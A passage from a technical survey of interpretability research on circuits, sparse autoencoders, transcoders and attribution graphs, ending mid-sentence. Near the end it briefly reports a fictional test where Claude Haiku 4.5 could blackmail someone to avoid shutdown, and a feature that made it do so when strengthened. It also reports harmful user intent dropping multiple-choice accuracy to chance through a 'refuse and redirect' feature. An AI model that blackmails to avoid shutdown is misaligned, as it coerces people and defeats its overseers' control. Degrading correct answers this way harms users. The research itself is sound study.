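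When a circuit fails on new prompts, the next step would be to find out how much is missing from it. Ten extra edges repaired the indirect-object circuit when both names occurred twice, so its failure only showed that it was incomplete. But no small addition to a copying circuit would give it a memorised mapping, so if it fails on prompts that need one, that is evidence of a different mechanism.

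Researchers should also compare the circuit's output with the model's, not just with the right answer. On prompts with two repeated names, the original indirect-object circuit would have passed an accuracy test for a reason unrelated to how the model works. Makou and colleagues relied mostly on accuracy, which is less of a problem for them because their larger models nearly always answered correctly.

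*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b. The circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject encode whether it is singular or plural, the head moves this information to the position before the verb, and eight neurons there affect the choice of verb. Yao and colleagues found the circuit on prompts such as "The guard near the doctors", then tested it on other structures.

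They measured the circuit's necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when they replace the circuit's activations with averages. On the original sentences, the preference fell from 3.48 to 0.76, a drop of 78%. To measure sufficiency, they replaced the circuit's activations with those from the same sentence when its subject had the opposite number. The preference went from 3.48 to −2.29. Changing the subject itself would have taken it to −3.48, so the circuit accounted for 83% of the change.

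| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "The guard near the doctors" (original) | 78% | 83% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
| "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also held for new subjects and verbs. In this model, one small circuit carries most of the agreement signal across several templates and in natural text. This is evidence against the idea that every template needs its own circuit, although Wu and colleagues studied different models. Yao and colleagues don't claim that the circuit is complete. Another head carries a weaker version of the same signal, and the rest of the model kept running during the tests, so the 18 neurons and one head might not do the task alone.

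The circuit failed when Yao and colleagues put an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". They chose adverbs as a hard test because the circuit's last eight neurons act at the word just before the verb, which was always a noun in the original sentences. But the lack of a noun there can't fully explain the failure, since the circuit works on "The guard that the doctor liked", where the word in that position is a verb. Most people would say that adding "often" leaves the task unchanged, so Yao and colleagues had to test such sentences to discover that the circuit does not cover them.

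### Predicting which problems a model will get wrong

If a circuit describes how a model succeeds on one kind of prompt, it might also help predict where the model will fail on another. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested this on 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, so "44 + 22 =" became "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". Median accuracy was 87% in digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian.

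For each format, they ranked the MLP neurons by how much each made the model more likely to give its own answer than the one it gave when plus and minus signs were swapped, and took the top 1% as the circuit. They used the model's own answers, even wrong ones, because a search based on the correct answers would have found neurons that could produce those answers rather than the neurons the model was using.

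The circuits for words had little in common with the circuit for digits. If each circuit had 100 neurons, the English one would share about 25 with the digit circuit, the Spanish one 14 and the Italian one 13. Accuracy was also highest in English and lowest in Italian. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate in English (correlation 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the trend in Italian was not statistically significant.

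Overlap was therefore informative here, although Makou and colleagues found that it was almost unrelated to transfer within each of their models. One likely reason is that the larger Pythia models nearly always copied correctly, so there was little difference in performance to predict. The correlation in arithmetic may also have a common cause. For example, training on more arithmetic in English words might give a model both a more similar circuit and better accuracy.

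De Varda and colleagues could also predict whether the model would solve a given problem. For each problem written in words, they added up the scores of the digit circuit's neurons to measure how strongly the problem engaged that circuit. The model almost always got the answer wrong when engagement was low, and was right more often, but not reliably, when it was high. De Varda and colleagues conclude that they can predict failure more confidently than success. One would expect this if the circuit handles only part of the task, since a model that adds correctly can still misread "forty-four" or write the sum incorrectly in Spanish.

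The scores are estimates, so the circuit's neurons were also patched directly. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, the model was more often right on the problems where patching had a larger effect. A random set of neurons predicted accuracy much less well. Prediction also depended on which problems were used to find the circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, a digit circuit found using only problems that the model got wrong was nearly useless for predicting accuracy on problems written in words.

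The entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, is a simpler predictor than the circuit and a better one. In Llama-3.1-8B, entropy explained 11.9% of the variation in whether English answers were right, and the circuit explained 11.0%. The gap was much larger in Spanish (20.4% to 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% to 6.0%). The circuit did add some information that entropy lacked, and it did at least as well as classifiers trained on 2,000 digit problems to predict whether the model would be right.

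De Varda and colleagues have no theory of why the method works or when it should fail. Their circuits are sets of neurons, and they did not determine what the neurons compute. A model could use the same neurons in different procedures for two formats, as GPT-2 small does with head 9.9 for the two name orders.

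## Feature circuits and attribution graphs: what finer parts reveal

A circuit diagram made of heads can't show that head 9.9 works in two different ways, because the head is its smallest unit. Since 2024, researchers have increasingly built circuits from learned features instead.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built such circuits for the small model Pythia-70M. They first trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few features:

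x = f<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + … + b + ε

Here v<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature i, f<sub>i</sub> is its strength, and b is a constant. The error term ε is the part of x that the SAE fails to reproduce, and it accounted for 1–15% of the variance in x.

Marks and colleagues treated the features and error terms as parts of the model and estimated their effects with the gradient methods that automated search applies to edges. They averaged these effects over a set of prompts and kept the parts with the largest averages. These parts are finer, but the result is still a task-level circuit, and opposite effects on different prompts can cancel in the average.

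On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 of these parts accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half of it. This comparison makes the features look better than they are, because the parts include error terms, and each error term is a whole vector that can carry almost any information. When the researchers removed the error terms from the residual stream, the circuits did much worse.

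The features made the circuits readable. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the end of the relative clause and carry that information past it, and others promote the matching verb. But to keep the labelling manageable, Marks and colleagues limited this circuit to 86 parts, and its faithfulness was only 0.21.

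Readable features can be useful even when the circuit is incomplete. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender always predicted profession. A person then read through the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed to be about gender. This raised accuracy on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5%, though neither the training nor the removal used examples that separated gender from profession.

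### Transcoders

An SAE describes what a layer represents, but not how an MLP block computes it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates another feature after the MLP block. Patching can show this on one prompt, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature would fail to activate it on other prompts.

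A transcoder avoids this problem because it takes the MLP block's place. Each feature has an encoder vector e, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector d, which it writes to the residual stream. At a single token position, the direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j is:

contribution = a<sub>i</sub> × (d<sub>i</sub> · e<sub>j</sub>)

The activation a<sub>i</sub> depends on the prompt, but the product in brackets, a virtual weight, is the same on every input. A contribution between token positions passes through attention heads, so it also depends on how strongly they attend, which varies with the prompt.

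Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Later comparisons of accuracy at a given sparsity have produced conflicting results. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries, found that transcoders performed worse than SAEs trained on MLP outputs at all six layers they compared. The main reason to use transcoders in circuit analysis is therefore that the connections between their features are simple.

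### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues replaced ordinary transcoders with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose features can write to all later layers as well as their own. Models often repeat a step over several layers to keep a signal strong, and per-layer transcoders learn a separate feature for each repetition. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in the first layer. In one capital-city analogy example, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

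In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another over several layers, which the CLT's shorter path leaves out. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the CLT's graph is easier to read partly because it omits some of the mechanism.

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer research model completes with "DAG". They build the graph in five steps:

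1. Replace every MLP block with the CLT.
2. At each layer and token position, subtract the CLT's output from the real MLP output and add the difference back as a fixed error term.
3. Freeze the attention patterns at their values on this prompt, along with the factors by which the model rescales its vectors (normalisation).
4. Draw an edge from each active source s to each later feature or output t, with strength a<sub>s</sub> × w<sub>s→t</sub>. The weight w<sub>s→t</sub> adds up all the direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.
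5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

To measure influence, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. If the matrix A holds the rescaled edges, then A² gives the strength of all two-step paths, A³ of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other is:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)<sup>−1</sup> − I

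For example, suppose the output receives 6 units from a "say DAG" feature and 2 from an error term, and the feature receives 3 units from input tokens and 3 from other error terms. The feature's influence on the output is 6/8 = 0.75, and the input tokens' influence is 0.75 × 3/6 = 0.375. The other 0.625 comes from error terms, which have no inputs and nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues call the input tokens' share the replacement score. On one example prompt it was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders.

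Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour explained by 20%. The remaining graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers label the features and group similar ones by hand. Human experts also derive the final circuit in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to models that process images as well as text.

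In the finished diagram for "DAG", three paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote features for saying its first letter in the right position, which in turn promote "say DAG". When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" in the original model, the features for "say DA_" became weaker, as the graph predicted. The word "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which positions the attention heads attend to, which the graph doesn't explain.

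### Why an exact graph holds for only one prompt

With the error terms and frozen values in place, the simplified model's output exactly matches the original's on the chosen prompt. The outputs would match with any dictionary, however poor, because the error terms supply whatever it misses, so the match isn't evidence that the graph shows the right mechanism.

The frozen values also differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose a feature at "Digital" has an activation of 2, a head attends to that word with a strength of 0.9, and the fixed weights contribute a factor of 3. The edge then has a strength of 2 × 0.9 × 3 = 5.4. On a prompt where the feature has the same activation but the head attends with a strength of 0.1, the edge has a strength of 0.6.

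The graph can also be wrong about the effect of changing a feature, even on the prompt it was built from. If we halve the feature's activation, the graph predicts that its contribution will fall to 2.7. But the feature may also help attract the head's attention. If halving the activation lowers the attention to 0.5, the real contribution is 1 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The error terms have the same limitation, since the graph keeps them fixed when earlier features change, even if the real errors would change.

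### Intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

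To test the two-step route, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the Texas step, because the swap changed the answer in the specific way the graph predicted.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model sometimes plans a rhyme before it starts the line, which would have been hard to guess from the output. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model write a line ending in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the chosen word 70% of the time. But they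 found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or the dictionary may lack features for some of the words.

The researchers estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from these successes. The method failed on a request for malicious code that contained scrambled capital letters and misspellings. The model refused the request, but nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal.

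Graphs can also omit a mechanism because they include only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. An answer about Michael Jordan depends partly on these features being inactive, but the graph for that prompt leaves them out. Researchers found the mechanism by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

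### How closely the replacement follows the model

The full replacement model is a harder test, because it has no error terms to correct its mistakes and computes its own attention patterns. With the largest CLT, which had 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original about 50% of the time. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

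Larger dictionaries reproduced the MLP outputs more accurately. The error fell to about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Agreement on the next token also improved with dictionary size.

But a replacement model can produce the right activations by different steps than the original, so Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to features in both models and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately, but were slightly worse at matching the direction of the original model's effects and much worse at matching their size.

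These tests kept attention frozen in both models, so they would have missed any difference that arises because a change redirects attention.

Results were better for individual edges. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Still, some confirmations are nearly automatic. If the graph has feature A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A almost has to weaken B, because the direct connection is linear and attention is frozen. Measuring the effects on C and on the output is a stronger test of the graph.

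The interventions were also often stronger than anything that normally happens in the model. Ameisen and colleagues usually chose the range of layers with the largest effect and often had to push features to negative values to change the output. To make Claude 3.5 Haiku give synonyms instead of antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate synonym features at six times their normal strength. Such experiments can confirm that a group of features pushes the output in the expected direction, but not that the graph has the right size for each effect.

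### The "during" test and feature splitting

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the same features are active whenever Claude 3.5 Haiku does the same thing, using twelve prompts that it completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, not even those that might be labeled "say 'during'", and the features became less general as the dictionary grew. This suggests that finer features are not the natural parts of a general mechanism, since such parts should be active on all of these prompts.

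Researchers call this feature splitting, and the training objective helps explain it. Suppose the model uses one general signal for "during" and adds some detail that depends on whether the text is about a war or a holiday. A small dictionary might use one feature for the general signal and another for the detail. A larger one has room for separate "during a war" and "during a holiday" features, so it needs only one active feature per prompt instead of two, and training rewards using fewer. The two prompts then have no feature in common, although the model uses the same general signal on both.

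In a related problem called feature absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. For example, a general feature for American cities might exclude New York and Los Angeles.

Both problems make it harder to build a general account from graphs for single prompts. Merging the graphs for the twelve prompts would give us a longer list of features without showing that they belong to a common mechanism. Smaller dictionaries would have more general features but capture less of the model's computation.

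To compensate for the splitting, Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand into "supernodes". In the "DAG" prompt, for example, three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, and all three features affect the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues also tried automatic clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate more of this work.

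Grouping features by hand is partly a matter of judgement, and the right grouping depends on the prompt. A feature about Texas law may belong with other Texas features in a question about a state capital, but could belong in a different group in a question about courts. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, which reduced the risk of choosing groups to fit the results.

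Experiments also often require grouping features. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that removing a single CLT feature usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B made any difference when removed alone. This may be because several features do the same job, as with the name movers and their backups.

Splitting also affects attempts to measure how much prompts have in common. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were in all three pruned graphs. The other 10 were pruned from at least one graph because they had too little influence there. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the generalisation they find through shared features as a lower bound.

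### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Frozen attention can make a graph useless even if its features are good. For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the predicted "Sally", but it doesn't explain why the model attended to the first one. Researchers had already explained this in small models by analysing attention heads by hand, so Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is in some ways a step backwards here. In another example, the model answers "B" when asked whether World War II ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph traces this answer to the letter "B" in the question but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

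Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. A head's attention score is a product of two vectors, one from the position that is looking (the query) and one from the position it might look at (the key). If both vectors are sums of features, the score can be multiplied out into contributions from pairs:

score = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>j</sub>(v<sub>i</sub> · W<sub>QK</sub>u<sub>j</sub>) + terms for biases and errors

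Here a<sub>i</sub> and v<sub>i</sub> are the activation and direction of a feature at the query position, b<sub>j</sub> and u<sub>j</sub> are those of a feature at the key position, and W<sub>QK</sub> is the matrix the head uses to compare them. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph, to tell which heads' scores needed explaining.

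In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attend to names in general and to the name of an aunt or uncle in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" in these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3–10% of all the heads, apparently because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of those other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions.

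In the question about World War II, a "correct answer" feature is active at 1945. The heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the model has to answer a multiple-choice question. Turning the feature down at the right answer and up at a wrong one supported this explanation.

The method also has drawbacks. Kamath and colleagues switched from transcoders to SAEs at every layer so that each edge passes through only one layer of attention. This makes attributions through MLP blocks nonlinear and may make the explanations more specific to the prompt. The method also explains the score at each position separately, although a head's final attention depends on how the scores compare across positions. Researchers must still look by hand for features that drew attention away from other positions.

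Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) tests the method on a larger set of prompts, consisting of 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to about chance when the user expressed a harmful intention before asking the question. The "correct answer" feature was still usually more active at the right answer, so the errors were not simply due to a failure to identify it.

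The feature pairs pointed to a conflict in the heads that select the answer. Features for correct answers attracted attention, while a "refuse and redirect" feature at the query position interacted with features for harmful content in the answers and reduced it. Interventions on these features had large effects:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 100% |
| Question with harmful intention | 48.1% |
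| The same, with "refuse and redirect" suppressed | 93% |
| The same, with harm detection strengthened at the wrong answer | 81% |

This is stronger evidence for a general mechanism than a graph of one prompt, because suppressing the same feature restored most of the lost accuracy across the whole set. But the account is incomplete. If the harm feature draws attention away from an answer, weakening it at the right answer should work as well as strengthening it at the wrong one, but weakening it didn't consistently help. Anthropic suggests that the model may spread its assessment of harm over several features and layers. It also found that the SAEs' error terms play a part, which it has not explained. It presents the results as preliminary.

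### Changing the threshold or the dictionary

Researchers can get very different graphs from the same prompt if they prune at different thresholds. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) computed one attribution graph and pruned it at three thresholds. The pruned graphs had 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges, and only 2.5% of the edges in the largest graph appeared in all three. Parekh recommends treating these shared edges as a stable core.

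The core had 625 edges, as many as the smallest graph, so every edge that survived the strictest pruning had also survived the others. Agreement between the three graphs therefore shows that an edge is strong, but it isn't independent confirmation that the edge is real. The core carried 78% of the total influence, compared with 93% for the largest graph. Further patching experiments suggested that the positions it picked out mattered to the original model. Parekh leaves comparisons between different dictionaries to future work.

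Even with a fixed dictionary, a small intervention can change which features are active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied SAEs that keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. Suppose three features score 5, 3 and 2.9, and the SAE keeps two. If an intervention lowers the second score to 2.8, that feature drops from 3 to 0 and the third jumps from 0 to 2.9. A standard attribution graph keeps the original two features, so it predicts only that the second will fall by 0.2.

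In small Pythia models, removing one feature changed the set of active features at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. The standard graph's predictions for one pair of layers had a median error of 0.739, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. When Li recalculated which features would be active, the error fell to 0.121. The problem was much smaller for SAEs that keep every feature with a positive score, because their features' activations rise gradually from zero instead of jumping. The CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues use a third rule, which sets a separate threshold for each feature.

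Although the improved method predicted the features more accurately, it predicted the model's behavior less accurately than the standard graph did. Li inserted the predicted features back into Pythia-70M and measured the error in predicting its preference between singular and plural verbs. The error was 0.285 with the improved method, 0.146 with the standard graph and 0.237 when predicting no change. When features switched on or off, the reconstructed activation changed more than the real one, and in the original model a change in the SAE's error cancelled the excess. So a feature may appear in a graph or disappear from it because of the SAE's cutoff rather than a new step in the model's computation.

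Retraining the dictionary changes the features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, starting the two in each pair from different random points. Two transcoders with about 32,000 features each had some 9,800 in common. Two with a million each had only 22,000 in common, so the share fell from about 30% to 2%. Nearly half of those 22,000 closely matched a single neuron of the original model.

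Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that many of the features that don't match neurons may not correspond to anything stable in the MLP block. In their main example, the features that did match neurons accounted for almost all of the transcoder's similarity to the block's response to small changes in its input. They also report early signs, from two small CLTs, that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful to the original model. Transcoders did have features for many specific two-word phrases that no single neuron picked out, so features that don't match neurons can still be readable and useful, but it is uncertain whether the model uses them as units.

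A low count of matching features may exaggerate the difference between two dictionaries, because one may split a concept that the other keeps whole. Li compared graphs from SAEs trained from different random starting points and allowed each feature to correspond to a combination of features in the other SAE. This reconstructed 57% of the graph, compared with 22% when each feature could match only one other. For the part involving the first SAE's active features, the figure was 85%, but it fell to 47% when the second graph included only its own active features, as published graphs normally do. Most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff. Two graphs of the same prompt can therefore contain much of the same information even when their labelled nodes appear to describe different mechanisms.

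## Reading general connections from the weights

The edges of an attribution graph apply to one prompt, but the virtual weights behind them are the same on every input. Reading those weights is the most direct way to explain a model as a whole, and Dunefsky and colleagues developed circuit analysis with transcoders mainly to make this possible.

### Virtual weights between features

In an ordinary transcoder, the virtual weight between two features is the inner product of the one vector that the first writes and the vector that the second reads. In a cross-layer transcoder, the first feature writes several vectors, which have to be added up. Suppose feature s is in layer 3 and feature t is in layer 6. If a<sub>s</sub> is the activation of s and e<sub>t</sub> is the encoder vector of t, the input that t gets directly from s is:

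a<sub>s</sub> × [(d<sub>3</sub> + d<sub>4</sub> + d<sub>5</sub>) · e<sub>t</sub>]

Here d<sub>3</sub>, d<sub>4</sub> and d<sub>5</sub> are the vectors that s writes at layers 3, 4 and 5, and the part in square brackets is the virtual weight, V<sub>st</sub>. If the three vectors add up to (2, 1, 0) and e<sub>t</sub> is (1, −1, 3), the virtual weight is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. For any input text, an activation of 4 in s adds 4 to t's input, and an activation of 0.5 adds 0.5.

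The same calculation works for tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the embedding of every token in GPT-2 small's vocabulary by the encoder vector of one early feature. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, many of them Polish. From these tokens, the researchers could guess what the feature detects without running the model on any text.

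### Why unrelated features are connected

All features share one residual stream. The virtual weight between two features is exactly zero only if the direction one writes is perpendicular to the direction the other reads. This can't be true of every pair when millions of features are in superposition. In 4,000 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have an inner product of about 0.016 in magnitude. But 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs, and the largest inner product among that many random pairs would be about 0.13, eight times the typical magnitude.

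Training can also leave large weights between features that are never active together. Suppose a feature for Korean poetry has a strong positive weight to a feature for tax law. On a Korean poem, the weight pushes the tax feature up, but the push has no effect if the tax feature's other inputs always keep it below its threshold. Training then does little to remove the weight. Researchers call such connections interference weights because they come from features crowding the stream and do nothing useful for the model.

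Ameisen and colleagues found many likely examples. In their 18-layer research model, they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. Two of the connected features, another for game names and one for ultimate frisbee, made sense, but many of the others had no clear relation to games. They then checked which pairs among 1,000 features were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in that text. Some of these pairs may be active together on rarer text, so Ameisen and colleagues call the result suggestive.

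One response is to use only the weights that stand out, and then check them. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) automated this. For each feature, the method collects the tokens and earlier features with unusually large weights to it, and adds the tokens already found for those earlier features. It then runs the model on each candidate token and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature. The method produced a confirmed description for 58.8% of transcoder features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B.

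These descriptions were at least as clear as those a language model wrote from examples of text that activated the features, but they more often failed to cover text that the features responded to. The method did worst in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. In layer 12 of Gemma, most features depended heavily on context. Weights alone can therefore identify many features that respond to particular words, but not features that need several words in the right arrangement.

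### Weighting connections by co-occurrence

Another response is to measure how often two features are active together. Dunefsky and colleagues had already used expected residual attribution (ERA), which is the average direct contribution of s to t over a large sample of tokens, counting only tokens on which t is active:

ERA<sub>st</sub> = V<sub>st</sub> × E[a<sub>s</sub> · 1(a<sub>t</sub> > 0)]

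E is the average over tokens, and 1(a<sub>t</sub> > 0) is 1 if t is active and 0 otherwise. Ameisen and colleagues noted that weak activations often have no clear meaning, so they gave more importance to tokens on which t is strongly active. They called the result target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA<sub>st</sub> = V<sub>st</sub> × E[a<sub>s</sub>a<sub>t</sub>] / E[a<sub>t</sub>]

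For example, suppose a target feature has an activation of 2 on 10 tokens out of 1,000 and is inactive on the rest. It has four possible sources:

| Source | Virtual weight | When the source is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Never with the target | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | At strength 3, on 8 of the target's 10 tokens | 0.012 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.05 | At strength 30, on all 10 | 0.015 | 1.5 |
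| D | −6 | Only where it keeps the target off | 0 | 0 |

For B, E[a<sub>s</sub>a<sub>t</sub>] is 8 × 3 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.048 and E[a<sub>t</sub>] is 10 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.02. Their ratio, 2.4, multiplied by the weight of 0.5 gives 1.2. Both scores correctly remove A, which has a large weight but never acts on the target while the target is active. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of the game-name feature by TWERA, the two sensible connections stayed near the top and many unrelated ones disappeared.

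Sources C and D show two drawbacks of the correction. C ranks above B, although its weight is only a tenth as large, because it is so often and so strongly active with the target. In the real data, too, many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA scores, so the ranking depended heavily on co-occurrence. The ranking therefore partly reflects the text sample, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that a different sample could change it. D is a real and important connection, since it prevents the target from activating, but it gets the same score as A because the better a feature inhibits its target, the less often the two are active together.

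Both scores also leave out attention, because they cover only what one feature passes to another at the same token position. Researchers could compute a separate set of weights through every attention head, but they would need to know which tokens each head attends to and when, and to account for heads in different layers that can act in sequence.

Even so, TWERA can help researchers predict what a feature does. In May 2026, Anthropic described two features that were both active on the prompt "What is the color of grass?" and looked almost identical. Each responded to text about the colour green and promoted words for green. But when researchers suppressed them one at a time, only suppressing the second changed the model's answer, from "Green" to "Red". When they used TWERA to rank the features that each one fed into, the first one's were about hexadecimal colour codes, and the second one's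 were about naming colours and included one for saying "green". This suggested that the first feature should matter when the model has to give the hex value of green. On that prompt, suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

The researchers then assembled 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's behaviour on a given prompt. They asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the candidates and scored the correct feature's position as (rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1). A perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5.

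| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, with the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, with downstream features ranked by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With five candidates, a score of 0.355 puts the right feature in position 2.4 on average, compared with 3 for guessing. The improvement is modest and comes from only 10 groups, but the downstream features were more informative than the promoted tokens. In a separate test, the researchers examined several desperation-related features in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a fictional scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one had downstream connections related to acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and it was the only one that made the model blackmail the person when strengthened.

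### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues also dealt with interference in a simpler way, by studying fewer features. This led to their most complete general account, which describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers below 100.

The analysis began with a single prompt, "calc: 36+59=", whose attribution graph has three main paths. One handles only last digits, leading from features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 to features for a sum ending in 5. Another adds approximate sizes to get a sum of about 92, and a third works at an intermediate precision. Together they determine the answer, since 95 is the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

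Interventions largely confirmed that the paths are separate. When the researchers suppressed the features for the last digit of 36, the last-digit path weakened while the approximate path remained mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the last digit of 59 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the first result's match with 9 + 9 may be partly a coincidence.

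They then extended the analysis from one sum to all 10,000 sums between 0+0 and 99+99. For each feature, they drew a grid with one number on each axis and marked the sums that activated the feature. A diagonal stripe means the feature responds to a particular total, and a regular pattern of dots means it responds to last digits. The grid includes every sum in this range, so it fully describes the feature's behaviour on these sums.

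The researchers kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts, then read the connections from the virtual weights between them. The 18-layer model, which adds in a similar but less precise way, had 2,931 such features. These form about 4 million pairs, compared with about 50 trillion for a full dictionary of 10 million features. Most connections in this smaller set had a clear meaning without any correction for co-occurrence.

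The features fell into three main types. "Add" features detect one of the two numbers, or a property of it such as its last digit. Lookup-table features detect a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. Sum features represent a property of the result, such as a last digit of 5. The weights connect add features to lookup-table features, and lookup-table features to sum features. Features for saying a number that ends in 5 get input from the 6 + 9 lookup feature and also from the one for 7 + 8. The 7 + 8 feature plays no part in the original prompt, 36 + 59, so the graph for that prompt could not show routes like this one.

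The lookup features are there for a mathematical reason. A feature adds up its inputs and activates if the total exceeds a threshold. If it receives p(a) from the first number and q(b) from the second, then:

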